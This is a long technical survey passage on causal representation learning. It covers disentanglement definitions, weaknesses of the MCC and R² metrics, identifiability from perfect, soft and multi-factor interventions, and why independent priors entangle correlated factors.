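The formula zᵢ = hᵢ(g_π(i)) contains no intervention, causal graph or time order, so it is arguably not a causal definition. It also applies when the factors are independent and do not affect one another. Anyone with a table of factors and latents that covers all the combinations can check it without intervening on anything. On this view, interventions are only evidence. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) use data from several domains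 that differ by interventions on a few factors, and these differences help an algorithm estimate the latents. Other evidence can help too. Lachapelle and colleagues, for example, also use the fact that each object in a scene depends on only a few others from one moment to the next.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the formula compares the latents with a list of factors, g, which somebody has to choose. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor with an ambient temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, and V = IR, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. Suppose that an encoder outputs T and V. If the factors are temperature and voltage, recovery is perfect. If they are temperature and current, it fails, because V depends on both. The measurements are the same in either case, but we could choose between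 the lists by looking at the apparatus. A battery sets the voltage and the current follows, whereas a current source sets the current and the voltage follows.

Several definitions make this causal content explicit. According to Joshi and colleagues, causal representation learning requires the recovered factors to behave as variables in a structural causal model, with predictable responses to interventions. Yao and colleagues count a latent causal model as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies. Lachapelle and colleagues include part of this requirement in their definition of complete disentanglement, under which the learned causal graph must also match the true one after relabelling. In their example of a robot, a ball and a tree, a model with a perfect latent for each object's position would still fail if its graph showed the ball pushing the tree.

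Both arguments seem right about different parts of the definition. The relation between latents and factors is an ordinary mathematical one, and it is sufficient for an artificial dataset, where the designer has already listed the factors. On real data, the difficulty is deciding which factors to list. Someone could declare g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ to be the true factors, and the sum-and-difference encoder would then satisfy the definition. The objection is that the workshop has a dial for hue but not for the sum, which is a claim about interventions.

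### Mean correlation coefficient and R²

To find out how nearly a trained encoder meets the definition, researchers usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use for this purpose to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, computes it in three steps:

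1. Calculate the correlation between every factor and every latent.
2. Match each factor with a different latent so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible.
3. Average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs.

Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to linear, so it suits recovery up to permutation and scaling. If hue is a standard Gaussian, its correlation with its own cube is 3/√15 ≈ 0.77. The encoder (g₂³, 1 − 2g₁) therefore has an MCC of 0.89, although it satisfies the elementwise definition. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, the MCC is 1, and Joshi and colleagues recommend this version for judging elementwise recovery.

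MCC can also be too high. Consider an encoder that mixes the factors symmetrically:

z₁ = g₁ + εg₂,  z₂ = εg₁ + g₂, with ε between 0 and 1.

If both factors have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, a calculation by Joshi and colleagues shows that each matched pair has correlation

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5 and independent factors, the score is 0.89, about the same as the Pearson score of the correct encoder with the cube. It rises to 0.96 in the workshop with two printers, where shape and colour have a correlation of 0.64, and to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, although the encoder mixes the factors to the same degree throughout. Its IRS stays at 2/3 whatever the correlation.

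How the score changes with correlation depends on the encoder. For (g₁ + g₂, g₁ − g₂), it falls from 0.71 to 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1, because the difference between two nearly equal factors carries little information about either. This is a counterexample to Joshi and colleagues' statement that the score approaches 1 for mixed encoders. The formula above gives a mixture of two factors an MCC of 1 only in the limit, whereas Yao and colleagues claim that it is exactly 1.

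There are other ways to get a high MCC. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, an encoder that kept only one factor out of ten scored 1, because their version of MCC averages only over matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 with one latent for every two samples, because some correlations are large by chance in a small sample and the matching step selects them.

When the true factors are unknown, researchers sometimes compute MCC between two training runs with different random starting points. A high score suggests that the method learns the same representation each time, but that representation could still mix the true factors.

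R², the other common measure, is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the latents explains. With a linear regression on all the latents, it equals 1 for any affine recovery, including that of the sum-and-difference encoder. Papers therefore tend to report MCC for single factors and R² for groups, as *CausalVerse* and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) do.

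Correlation between factors inflates R² for the factors an encoder leaves out. Suppose g₂ := g₁ + u, where g₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise u has variance 0.25. A latent that copies only g₁ still explains 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance of g₂. Yao and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with three causally related factors. They trained a latent to represent only the first factor, and its R² was 0.998 for that factor, 0.75 for the second and 0.80 for the third. When they mixed the second and third factors into the latent, its R² for those factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66. Treating a high R² for the second and third factors as a sign of mixing would therefore favor the mixed latent.

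Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a latent still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and counts how often the answer differs from the expected one. Over 50 simulated datasets, the clean latent averaged 0.12 wrong answers out of three and the corrupted one averaged 2. Like the intervention tests, T-MEX compares cases where the latent's own factor stays the same and another differs. It works with ordinary labelled data, but strongly correlated factors leave few such cases. Joshi and colleagues rate it as only partly insensitive to correlation.

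## How interventional data recovers the factors, and what it leaves mixed

A latent that recovers its factor passes the intervention tests, but the tests don't provide a way to find such a latent, and most of them require labels for the true factors. Identifiability theorems address a harder case, in which the learner has one set of ordinary photographs and other sets that were each taken after someone intervened on a factor. The learner has no record of the factors' values, and often no record of which factor changed. The mixing function is the same for every set. A theorem gives conditions under which every model that fits all the datasets must have latents that match the factors, for example up to order and scale. Because it assumes unlimited data and perfect training, it can show that the data are sufficient to recover the factors this way, but it doesn't establish that a particular program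 will do so.

### Holding one factor fixed

Ahuja and colleagues start with a result that needs no interventions. Suppose that every number in the observation is a polynomial in the factors, and that the learned generator is a polynomial of the same degree. If the model reconstructs every observation perfectly, then

z = A g + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The latents may still mix the factors, but only linearly.

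The case of one factor and degree two shows why. The true mixing function builds x from 1, g and g², and the generator builds the same x from 1, z and z². Under the theorem's conditions we can solve for z and z², so each is a polynomial in g of degree at most two. But if z contained a g² term, z² would contain a g⁴ term. So z must have the form ag + c.

Interventions then remove the linear mixing. Let g₁ be elongation and g₂ hue, both on continuous scales, and suppose that training produced

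z₁ = 2g₁ + 3g₂ + 1,  z₂ = g₁ − g₂.

A technician now sets g₁ to 0 and photographs many objects. In these photographs z₁ = 3g₂ + 1, which still varies with the hue. Ahuja and colleagues' method requires one latent to be constant on this dataset, so z₁ has to be replaced. The combination z₁ + 3z₂ = 5g₁ + 1 works because it equals 1 in every photograph. Any combination that isn't a multiple of it would still vary with the hue.

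In general, suppose a latent is linear in the factors and stays constant while gᵢ is fixed. Then the combined contribution of the other factors must be constant. If those factors can vary in every direction, their coefficients must be zero, so the latent is a multiple of gᵢ plus a constant. The learner doesn't need to know which factor the technician fixed, or at what value. With one such dataset per factor, the method recovers all the factors up to order, scale and a shift.

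The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The mixing function is a polynomial whose coefficient matrix has full column rank, which makes it invertible. The observation must therefore contain at least as many numbers as the polynomial has terms. For six factors and degree three, that is 84.
- The learned generator is a polynomial of the same degree, and the encoder doesn't squeeze the latents into fewer dimensions.
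- The support of the factors has an interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball. This excludes discrete factors such as the robot dataset's six shapes.
- When one factor is fixed, the support of the remaining factors also has an interior.

The last assumption prevents false matches. If every object with an elongation of 0 also had a hue of 0.5, the original z₁ would be 2.5 in all the technician's photographs and would be mistaken for a latent for elongation. With three factors, if g₂ always equalled g₃ in those photographs, g₁ + g₂ − g₃ would be mistaken for one too.

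Nothing in the list concerns causes, so the factors may affect one another, even in a cycle, or share a hidden cause, as shape and colour do in the workshop with two printers. The theorem does not even require an intervention, since any way of holding a factor constant will do. Ahuja and colleagues point out that it also covers data obtained by selecting the ordinary images with a particular background colour. Selecting and intervening usually give different proportions of the other factors' values, but the proof depends only on which values occur.

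### Mixing that is not polynomial

Real images are rarely low-degree polynomials in their factors, and with a general smooth mixing function, one do-intervention per factor is no longer enough. Consider the latents

z₁ = g₁(1 + g₂²),  z₂ = g₂.

This map is invertible, and z₁ is 0 whenever g₁ is 0, whatever the hue. The mixing is visible only at other values of g₁. At g₁ = 1, for example, z₁ is 1 + g₂².

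Two values are not enough either. If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the latent

z₁ = g₁ + 0.1 × g₁(g₁ − 1)g₂

is constant at g₁ = 0 and at g₁ = 1. Halfway between them it still responds to hue, but by at most 0.025. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with sufficiently many fixed values per factor, and some regularity conditions on the supports, the latent approximately equals an invertible function of its factor.

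Their experiments cover both situations. For polynomial mixing, they generated observations of 200 numbers each from six or ten factors, using polynomials of degree two or three. Training for reconstruction alone gave an MCC between 0.60 and 0.80, and using one do-intervention per factor raised it to between 0.95 and 1.00. The method worked even with ten factors and degree three, where the polynomial has 286 terms and the rank condition cannot hold with 200 observed numbers, so the condition is sufficient for the theorem but evidently not always necessary for the method to work.

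The image experiment used rendered pictures of two balls, with the balls' four coordinates as the factors. The coordinates were either independent or generated by a causal model in which the first ball's position affects the second's. The table gives the MCC for different numbers of do-interventions on each coordinate, averaged over five runs.

| Fixed values per coordinate | Independent | Linear causal model | Nonlinear causal model |
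|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

More interventions clearly helped at first, as the theory predicts, but the scores stopped rising at five to seven values per coordinate. Nine values per coordinate means 36 intervened datasets for only four factors. The final scores are hard to judge because the previous section showed two encoders with an MCC of 0.89, one that only rescaled its factors and one that mixed them.

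### One changed equation at a time

A perfect intervention can leave its target random, in which case no latent is constant and the method above doesn't apply. Squires and colleagues instead compare how the observations vary together before and after the intervention. They assume the causal model and the mixing function are both linear.

Their argument is easiest to follow with Gaussian noise. Let g₁ := u₁ and g₂ := a g₁ + u₂, where the noise terms have variances v₁ and v₂. The log-density of the factors is then a constant minus half of

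g₁²/v₁ + (g₂ − a g₁)²/v₂.

Each equation contributes one square, so an intervention on one factor replaces one square. If the target is g₁, the difference between the two datasets is a multiple of g₁² alone. If a perfect intervention targets g₂, the difference is g₂²/v₂′ − (g₂ − a g₁)²/v₂, where v₂′ is the new variance, and it contains two different squares. The learner can compute the same difference from the observations by subtracting one dataset's inverse covariance matrix from the other's. The rank of this difference is 1 if the target has no causes among the factors and 2 if it has some.

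The algorithm uses this to find the factors that have no causes, then the factors whose causes it has already found, and so on. Squires and colleagues prove that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor are enough to recover the factors, up to order and scale, and the causal graph between them. The proof uses only variances and covariances, so the noise does not have to be Gaussian.

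In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. Squires and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which only the cause is intervened on. With the factors renumbered to match the notation here, it is

g₁ := u₁,  g₂ := −g₁ + u₂,
x₁ = 2g₁ − 2g₂,  x₂ = −g₁ + 2g₂,

where both noise terms have variance 1. The observations have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16. An intervention that reduces the variance of g₁ to 1/4 changes these to 8, 6.25 and −7.

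Now let w = g₁ + g₂. This equals u₂, so it is independent of g₁, and we can write the observations as

x₁ = 4g₁ − 2w,  x₂ = −3g₁ + 2w.

A model with g₁ and w as its factors, and no arrow between them, gives exactly the same variances and covariances in both datasets. A perfect intervention on g₂ would rule this model out, because it would make g₂ independent of g₁, and w would then be correlated with g₁.

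This is a worst-case result. If the only intervention had been on g₂, the rank of 2 would have revealed the arrow, although preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the model's coefficients would still have been undetermined.

### Ratios of densities

We can extend this approach to nonlinear mixing by comparing how common the same photograph is in two datasets. The density of a photograph equals the density of its factors divided by a volume term that comes from the mixing function. That term is the same in both datasets, so it cancels:

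log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = log p₁(g) − log p₀(g).

The unchanged equations also cancel, so if the intervention targets gᵢ alone, the right-hand side contains only the new and old mechanisms of gᵢ.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) apply this in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. They keep the linear Gaussian model for the factors, so the difference in log-densities is a sum of squares, as in the example above. The same holds for any other set of latents with a linear Gaussian model. With an intervention on every factor, any such set must be linearly related to the factors, which reduces the problem to one like that of Squires and colleagues. The learner does not need to know which factor each intervention targets.

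Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the linear Gaussian model as well. According to Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, their general result needs two perfect interventions on each factor, and the learner must know which datasets form a pair. It is easy to see why pairs help. Suppose that two perfect interventions on hue give it Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and with means 0 and 1. Then

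log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = −(g₂ − 1)²/2 + g₂²/2 = g₂ − 1/2.

The comparison directly gives the hue of every photograph, up to a shift. With only one perfect intervention and the ordinary data, the difference would also contain the old mechanism, p(g₂ | g₁), so it would depend on elongation too.

The requirement to know the pairs is stronger than it sounds. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that when each intervention targets a single factor, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to relabelling.

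Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*. The score is the gradient of the log-density, so the difference between two datasets' scores is the gradient of the log of their density ratio. The gradient of g₂ − 1/2 has one nonzero entry in the true factors, (0, 1), but two in the latents rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), because there g₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The method searches for an encoder that makes these score differences as sparse as possible. With a general mixing function and a general causal model, it requires two perfect interventions per factor, but not information about which two target the same factor. With linear mixing, one per factor is enough.

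All of these methods compare whole datasets, and the photographs before and after an intervention can show different objects. *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs that show the same object before and after a random, unknown intervention. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such data counterfactual, because only the intervention differs and the noise terms stay the same. If hue affects no other factor, intervening on it changes only one factor within the pair, which rules out the rotated latents. If hue does affect other factors, they change too, but their noise terms don't, so the pair still contains information about the target. Such pairs are enough to recover the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation, even with general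 smooth mixing.

Pairs like these are hard to obtain. Jin and Syrgkanis object that such pairs require direct control over the hidden factors, and Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in biology.

| Result | Mixing function | Factor model | Interventions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per factor | Factors up to order and scale |
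| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per factor | Which factors are ancestors of which |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any, if the supports have an interior | One do-intervention per factor | Factors up to order, scale and shift |
| Ahuja and colleagues | General smooth | Any, with regularity conditions on the supports | Many do-interventions per factor | Approximately, up to order and elementwise transformation |
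| Buchholz and colleagues | General smooth | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per factor | Factors up to order, scale and shift |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Linear | General | One perfect per factor | Factors up to order and scale |
| Varıcı and colleagues | General smooth | General | Two perfect per factor | Factors up to order and elementwise transformation |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | General smooth | General | Two perfect per factor, in known pairs | Factors up to order and elementwise transformation |
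| Brehmer and colleagues | General smooth | General, with each factor an invertible function of its noise | Before-and-after pairs with random targets | Factors up to order and elementwise transformation |

In the table, results that allow a more general mixing function require a more restricted factor model, more interventions or more informative data. Almost every row also assumes that somebody can intervene on one hidden factor at a time. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that if nobody knows what the factors are, it is unclear how anyone could perform an intervention that affects exactly one of them. Filtering out unselective interventions, as Squires and colleagues suggest for cells, would solve part of this problem.

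### What a soft intervention cannot reveal

Many real interventions weaken a causal link without removing it. Ng and colleagues mention RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity, as a common example from genomics. Even unlimited data from such interventions can leave some factors mixed.

Let g₁ := u₁ and g₂ := a g₁ + u₂, and suppose that a soft intervention on g₂ changes a to a′. Consider the latents z₁ = g₁ and z₂ = g₂ + b g₁, where b is any number we like. They satisfy

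before: z₂ = (a + b) z₁ + u₂,
after: z₂ = (a′ + b) z₁ + u₂.

With a = 0.5, a′ = 0.2 and b = 1, the true coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the coefficient for the latents falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Both descriptions have the same graph and the same target, and the intervention is soft in both. They also produce the same photographs if the generator subtracts b z₁ from z₂ before drawing the image. Further soft interventions on g₂ don't help, because each one adds another pair of coefficients that differ by b. Interventions on g₁ don't help either, because they leave the equation for g₂ unchanged. We can exclude only the values of b that would make one of the latents' coefficients zero and so remove the arrow.

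A perfect intervention on g₂ sets a′ to 0, which makes the true g₂ independent of g₁. The mixed latent then satisfies z₂ = b z₁ + u₂, so it still depends on z₁ unless b = 0. If the learner knows that the intervention was perfect, it can therefore rule out every b except 0.

The learner needs to know what the intervention did, because the photographs alone cannot distinguish the true latents from the mixed ones. To someone who assumes the mixed latents, the perfect intervention looks like another soft one.

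Suppose the technician believes that the link is gone, but a small coefficient δ remains. A method that enforces independence will set b = −δ and return the latent g₂ − δ g₁. If δ is 0.05, the latent contains only a little of g₁, so a nearly perfect intervention is still useful to someone willing to treat it as perfect. Without that assumption, Jin and Syrgkanis's result applies however small δ is, so the ambiguity remains even when a soft intervention is almost perfect.

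### The surrounding set

With more than two factors, the rest of the graph can resolve some of these ambiguities. Jin and Syrgkanis describe the ones that remain with a definition they take from earlier work by Varıcı and colleagues. Factor gᵢ belongs to the surrounding set of gⱼ if

- gᵢ is a direct cause of gⱼ, and
- gᵢ is also a direct cause of everything that gⱼ directly causes.

Their example is the chain g₁ → g₂ → g₃. The surrounding set of g₃ is {g₂}, because g₂ causes g₃ and the other condition holds automatically, since g₃ has no effects. The surrounding set of g₂ is empty because g₂ causes g₃ directly and g₁ does not. The surrounding set of g₁ is empty because g₁ has no causes.

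Soft interventions cannot distinguish g₃ from g₂ + g₃. Suppose g₃ := f₃(g₂, u₃), and let z₂ = g₂ and z₃ = g₂ + g₃. Then z₃ := z₂ + f₃(z₂, u₃), which has the same cause and the same noise as the equation for g₃. This is true for any f₃, however it changes between datasets.

For g₂, the third factor resolves the ambiguity that would exist in a graph of only g₁ and g₂. A linear version shows how. Let g₃ := c g₂ + u₃, where c differs between datasets, and try to use z₂ = g₂ + b g₁ as a latent. Then

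g₃ = c z₂ − cb g₁ + u₃,

so g₃ now appears to depend directly on g₁, which the chain doesn't allow. We could try to hide this by using z₃ = g₃ + k g₁ in place of g₃. The coefficient of g₁ would then be k − cb, which is zero only if k = cb. But the encoder is the same for every dataset, so k is fixed, while c changes. One value of k cannot cancel the dependence in all of them.

A model with an extra arrow from g₁ to g₃ could still fit, but its two coefficients, −cb and c, would keep the same ratio in every dataset even as the mechanism changed. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude such coincidences by assuming that the coefficients vary in general directions.

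If g₁ does affect g₃ directly, the ambiguity returns. In the graph with arrows g₁ → g₂, g₁ → g₃ and g₂ → g₃, the surrounding set of g₂ is {g₁} and that of g₃ is {g₁, g₂}, so only g₁ is recovered unmixed. Likewise, only the first factor is recovered unmixed in larger graphs where every factor affects all the later ones. In any graph, a factor that has causes but no effects can be mixed with all its direct causes. In the earlier pendulum images, soft interventions would therefore leave the latents for the shadow mixed with the pendulum's angle and the light's position.

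Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this limit is exact. If each factor has enough different soft interventions and the learner knows which datasets share a target, the data determine the causal graph, and each latent depends only on its own factor and that factor's surrounding set. This holds even with a general causal model and smooth mixing. However, every model that meets these conditions has an alternative that fits equally well and whose latents depend on the whole surrounding set. The ambiguity remains even under the two standard assumptions that no arrow in the graph is redundant and that every independence in the data follows from the graph.

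Some soft interventions reveal more if we also know something about the support. Ahuja and colleagues return to the two balls and suppose that the first ball's position determines the region where the second can be. An imperfect intervention might weaken this influence until the second ball can reach any part of the box, although some positions remain more likely than others. Suppose g₁ and g₂, one coordinate from each ball, can take any pair of values from 0 to 1. The latent g₁ + g₂ then ranges from 0 to 1 when g₁ = 0 and from 1 to 2 when g₁ = 1. Because its range depends on g₁, a method that requires independent ranges will reject it.

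This doesn't contradict Jin and Syrgkanis, because the requirement on the ranges is an extra assumption. For polynomial mixing, this assumption makes it possible to separate the target from all the factors whose ranges are independent of the target's. The factors must have bounded ranges, because a single Gaussian and a sum of Gaussians can both take any value. A similar condition can replace interventions, which matters when factors are correlated.

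### Several factors changing at once

Interventions on single factors are also unrealistic in many fields. Jin and Syrgkanis cite psychology, where an intervention is likely to affect several variables at once. They therefore consider datasets from different environments, such as hospitals or laboratories, in which any or all of the mechanisms may differ but the causal graph and the mixing function must stay the same.

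Linear models can require fewer environments when each environment changes every factor's equation at once. With d factors, d sufficiently different environments of this kind are enough to recover the graph exactly and the factors up to their surrounding sets. With soft interventions on single factors, the number needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to d² in the worst case, because a factor with many direct causes requires many different versions of its equation and each intervention changes only one equation.

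The theorem requires that at most one noise term be Gaussian and that no two have the same distribution. These conditions allow the algorithm to separate the noise terms within each environment and match them between environments.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested the algorithm on 160 random models with five, eight or ten factors. It recovered the exact graph in about 80% of them. The median error was below 1%, not counting mixing within the surrounding set. With that mixing counted, errors were typically much larger for factors with a nonempty surrounding set, as the theory predicts. The results were quite sensitive to the threshold below which the algorithm treats a number as zero.

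Ng and colleagues no longer require linear mixing. Their environments may change one factor or several, through soft or perfect interventions, and the learner need not know which factors were targeted. Their method still recovers the whole causal graph, and each factor up to its surrounding set. An earlier result by Kun Zhang and colleagues (2024) also allowed general mixing and general environments, but it recovered much less. For the graph g₁ → g₂ ← g₃, each recovered latent could depend on all three factors. Ng and colleagues separate g₁ and g₃ from the other factors and leave only g₂ mixed.

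In return, they need Gaussian noise, either added to a nonlinear function of the causes or scaled by another such function. With simple added noise, the method relies on the following fact. A factor g_s with no effects appears in the log-density only through the term

−(g_s − f_s(causes))²/(2σ²).

The second derivative of this term with respect to g_s is −1/σ², which does not depend on any factor, so all third derivatives that involve g_s at least twice are zero. A factor with effects also appears in the nonlinear functions that determine those effects, so the second derivative with respect to it generally varies. This difference lets the method find a factor at the end of the graph, identify its causes, set it aside and repeat on the rest. The mechanisms cannot be linear in every environment, because all the third derivatives would then be zero and could not be used to determine the order.

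The method also needs many more environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 14 for a chain of three factors and 284 for ten factors that each affect all the later ones. The linear theorem needs only ten environments for ten factors. Their simulations used only three factors. In plots for a chain, the latents for g₁ and g₂ closely followed their factors, and the latent for g₃ showed the expected mixing with g₂.

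### A common framework

Many of these proofs compare log-densities between datasets. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a general framework that also covers models outside causal representation learning. In this framework, an attribute, such as the label of an environment or an intervention, determines the distribution of the factors, and the factors generate the observation. The paper calls the difference in log-density between two attributes an attribute potential. If two models produce the same observations for every attribute in the data, some invertible map connects their latents and preserves all the attribute potentials. To prove identifiability, one has to show that the only such maps are harmless ones, such as reorderings and rescalings.

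The framework relaxes the usual assumption that the datasets differ in enough ways to determine every factor, so less varied data can still give a partial result. In one family of models, each attribute a multiplies the density of the factors g by a term proportional to exp(λ(a) · g), where λ(a) is a vector. If the differences between these vectors span the whole space, the factors are determined up to an affine map. Suppose instead that there are three factors and the attributes in the data change only the first two components of λ. If this restriction holds for every model under consideration, we can still recover g₁ and g₂ up to an affine map of the pair, but the remaining latent could be almost anything.

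Yi and colleagues also show that a model can correctly predict the effects of new interventions without having separated the factors. The workshop with one printer makes half its objects round and makes round objects red with probability 0.9. One intervention raises the share of round objects to 0.8, and another lowers the probability that a round object is red to 0.6. These interventions multiply the frequency of round red objects by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Together they raise it from 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, a factor of 1.07, which is the product of 1.6 and 0.67, so the effects add on a log scale. Two models that make the same predictions for each intervention alone must therefore make the same predictions for the combination, as long as the interventions have different targets and leave the other mechanisms unchanged.

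The framework is general, but it only reduces each problem to a question about maps that preserve the attribute potentials. Answering that question still requires a separate argument for each type of model, usually the one from the original paper. The framework also assumes that the factors have positive density over the same set of values for every attribute. Soft interventions and random perfect ones can satisfy this assumption, but a do-intervention cannot, because it puts all the objects at a single value and leaves no density anywhere else. The framework therefore does not cover Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, whose proof depends on that change in the support.

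## Correlated factors: what the causal view solves and what it moves

Most image collections contain no interventions, and their factors are usually correlated. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height. People with long feet tend to be tall, partly because age and sex affect both. We would like a separate latent for each factor, but a model trained only on ordinary photographs may more easily learn a latent for overall size.

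A size latent works for a program that only has to imitate the photographs, but Träuble and colleagues argue that many users want to do more than that. The correlation may differ in the next dataset, for example if it covers another age group. An artist may want to lengthen the feet in a picture without making the person taller. A decision that should ignore a protected attribute, such as sex, is hard to make from latents that mix that attribute with something relevant.

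### Why an independent prior favours mixed latents

Let g₁ be foot length and g₂ height, both standardised and jointly Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.8. The model is a variational autoencoder with the usual prior of independent standard Gaussians. If z₁ controls only foot length and z₂ only height, the generator chooses the two independently and draws far too many short people with long feet. The following latents avoid this:

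z₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√3.6,  z₂ = (g₂ − g₁)/√0.4.

Both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so they are independent, as the prior requires. The first measures overall size, and the second measures how tall people are relative to their foot length. A generator that converts them back into foot length and height draws people in exactly the right proportions.

Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its latents are entangled.

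1. The average log-probability that the model gives to real photographs is a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution of photographs and the model's. It is highest when that divergence is zero.
2. If a photograph determines its factors, and the generator renders every setting of the factors correctly, this divergence equals the one between the true distribution of the factors and their distribution in generated photographs.
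3. In a disentangled model, each factor depends on its own latent. The prior makes the latents independent, so the factors in generated photographs are independent too. The true factors are not, so the divergence is above zero.
4. Mixed latents can bring it down to zero, as the size latent and its partner do. The proposition assumes that some smooth invertible map of this kind exists.

With a correlation of 0.8, the best disentangled model assigns each photograph a log-probability that is on average −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 lower than the true one. Its density for a photograph is therefore, on geometric average, 0.6 times the true density.

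When factors are correlated, the disentangled model fits the data less well than entangled ones. This is worse than the independent case, where Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that infinitely many entangled models fit equally well. The bias against the disentangled model comes from the fixed prior, so a designer could remove it by training the prior to match the correlation. The disentangled model would then fit perfectly, but so would many entangled ones, so the data would still not be enough to identify it.

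### The experiments of 2021

Real training maximises only a lower bound on the log-probability, and neural networks have preferences of their own, so the proposition does not settle what happens in practice. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised and used the same six methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. To induce a correlation, they drew two factors of each training image from

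p(g₁, g₂) ∝ exp(−(g₁ − αg₂)²/2σ²),

where α matches the ranges of the two factors and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The other factors stayed uniform and independent.

Their pairwise entanglement score starts with decision trees that predict each factor from the latents and show how heavily each prediction relies on each latent. Linking every factor to the latents it relies on gives a network, which gradually breaks up as links are removed from weakest to strongest. The score for two factors is the link strength at which they separate, so a high score means that they share important latents. The table gives the average score of the correlated pair, with the median of the other pairs in brackets.

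| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Robot dataset: the two joints | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller, though in the same direction, on the other two datasets. Standard disentanglement metrics showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, probably because they average over all the factors, so one bad pair hardly changes the average.

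At the strongest correlation setting on Shapes3D, even the model with the best DCI score mixed size and viewing angle in its latents, as the Gaussian example suggests. One latent changed both factors along the direction of their correlation, and another changed both across that direction. The model could still reconstruct scenes with combinations that had almost no chance of appearing in training, so it had retained the information about both factors but encoded it along the wrong axes.

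That would explain why a few labels helped so much. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the two factors and replaced the latents with its predictions. With 100 labelled images the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. Object colour has no natural order, which makes linear regression unsuitable, so they used a small neural network and 1,000 labels instead. The score for colour and size dropped from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle dropped only from 0.25 to 0.20.

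### Pairs that differ in one factor

The best results came from models trained on unlabeled pairs of images. Ada-GVAE, which Locatello et al. proposed in 2020, encodes both images and measures how far apart the two encoder distributions are for each latent. It treats latents with a large divergence as changed and the rest as shared. For the shared ones it averages the two distributions, so both reconstructions have to use the same values. Otherwise training proceeds as in a β-VAE.

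Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in a single, randomly chosen factor. When that factor was one of the two correlated ones, they preserved the correlation by drawing its new value from its distribution given the other, so it usually changed only a little. The models were much better disentangled than the unsupervised ones, and many reached a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation's strength.

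The foot-length example shows why the correlation does so little harm here. When two people differ only in height, by one unit, the size latent differs by 0.53 and its partner by 1.58. If the method allows only one latent to differ, the mixed code cannot reconstruct both photographs, but a code with separate latents for foot length and height can. The correlation limits how much a factor can change within a pair, but not how many factors change. Shu and colleagues' guarantee for pairs that differ in only one factor relies on the same fact.

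The remaining 1,020 models used pairs from simulated interventions. In the first set, a correlated factor could change to any value, as it could if a confounder caused the correlation. In the second, one factor caused the other, and only the cause could change freely. Disentanglement was again close to perfect in both sets.

### What the causal definitions settle

Methods that penalise dependence between latents would penalise the correct latents for foot length and height, as they would those for shape and colour in the workshop. Under the interventional definitions, these latents count as disentangled however strongly they are correlated, because changing only foot length leaves the height latent unchanged.

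The causal target also stays put when the population changes. One set of independent latents consists of foot length and the part of height that foot length does not predict:

z₁ = g₁,  z₂ = (g₂ − 0.8g₁)/0.6.

In a population where foot length and height have a correlation of 0.3, the same two latents have a correlation of −0.46, so a method that requires independent latents would have to learn new ones. The latents for foot length and height would still be correct.

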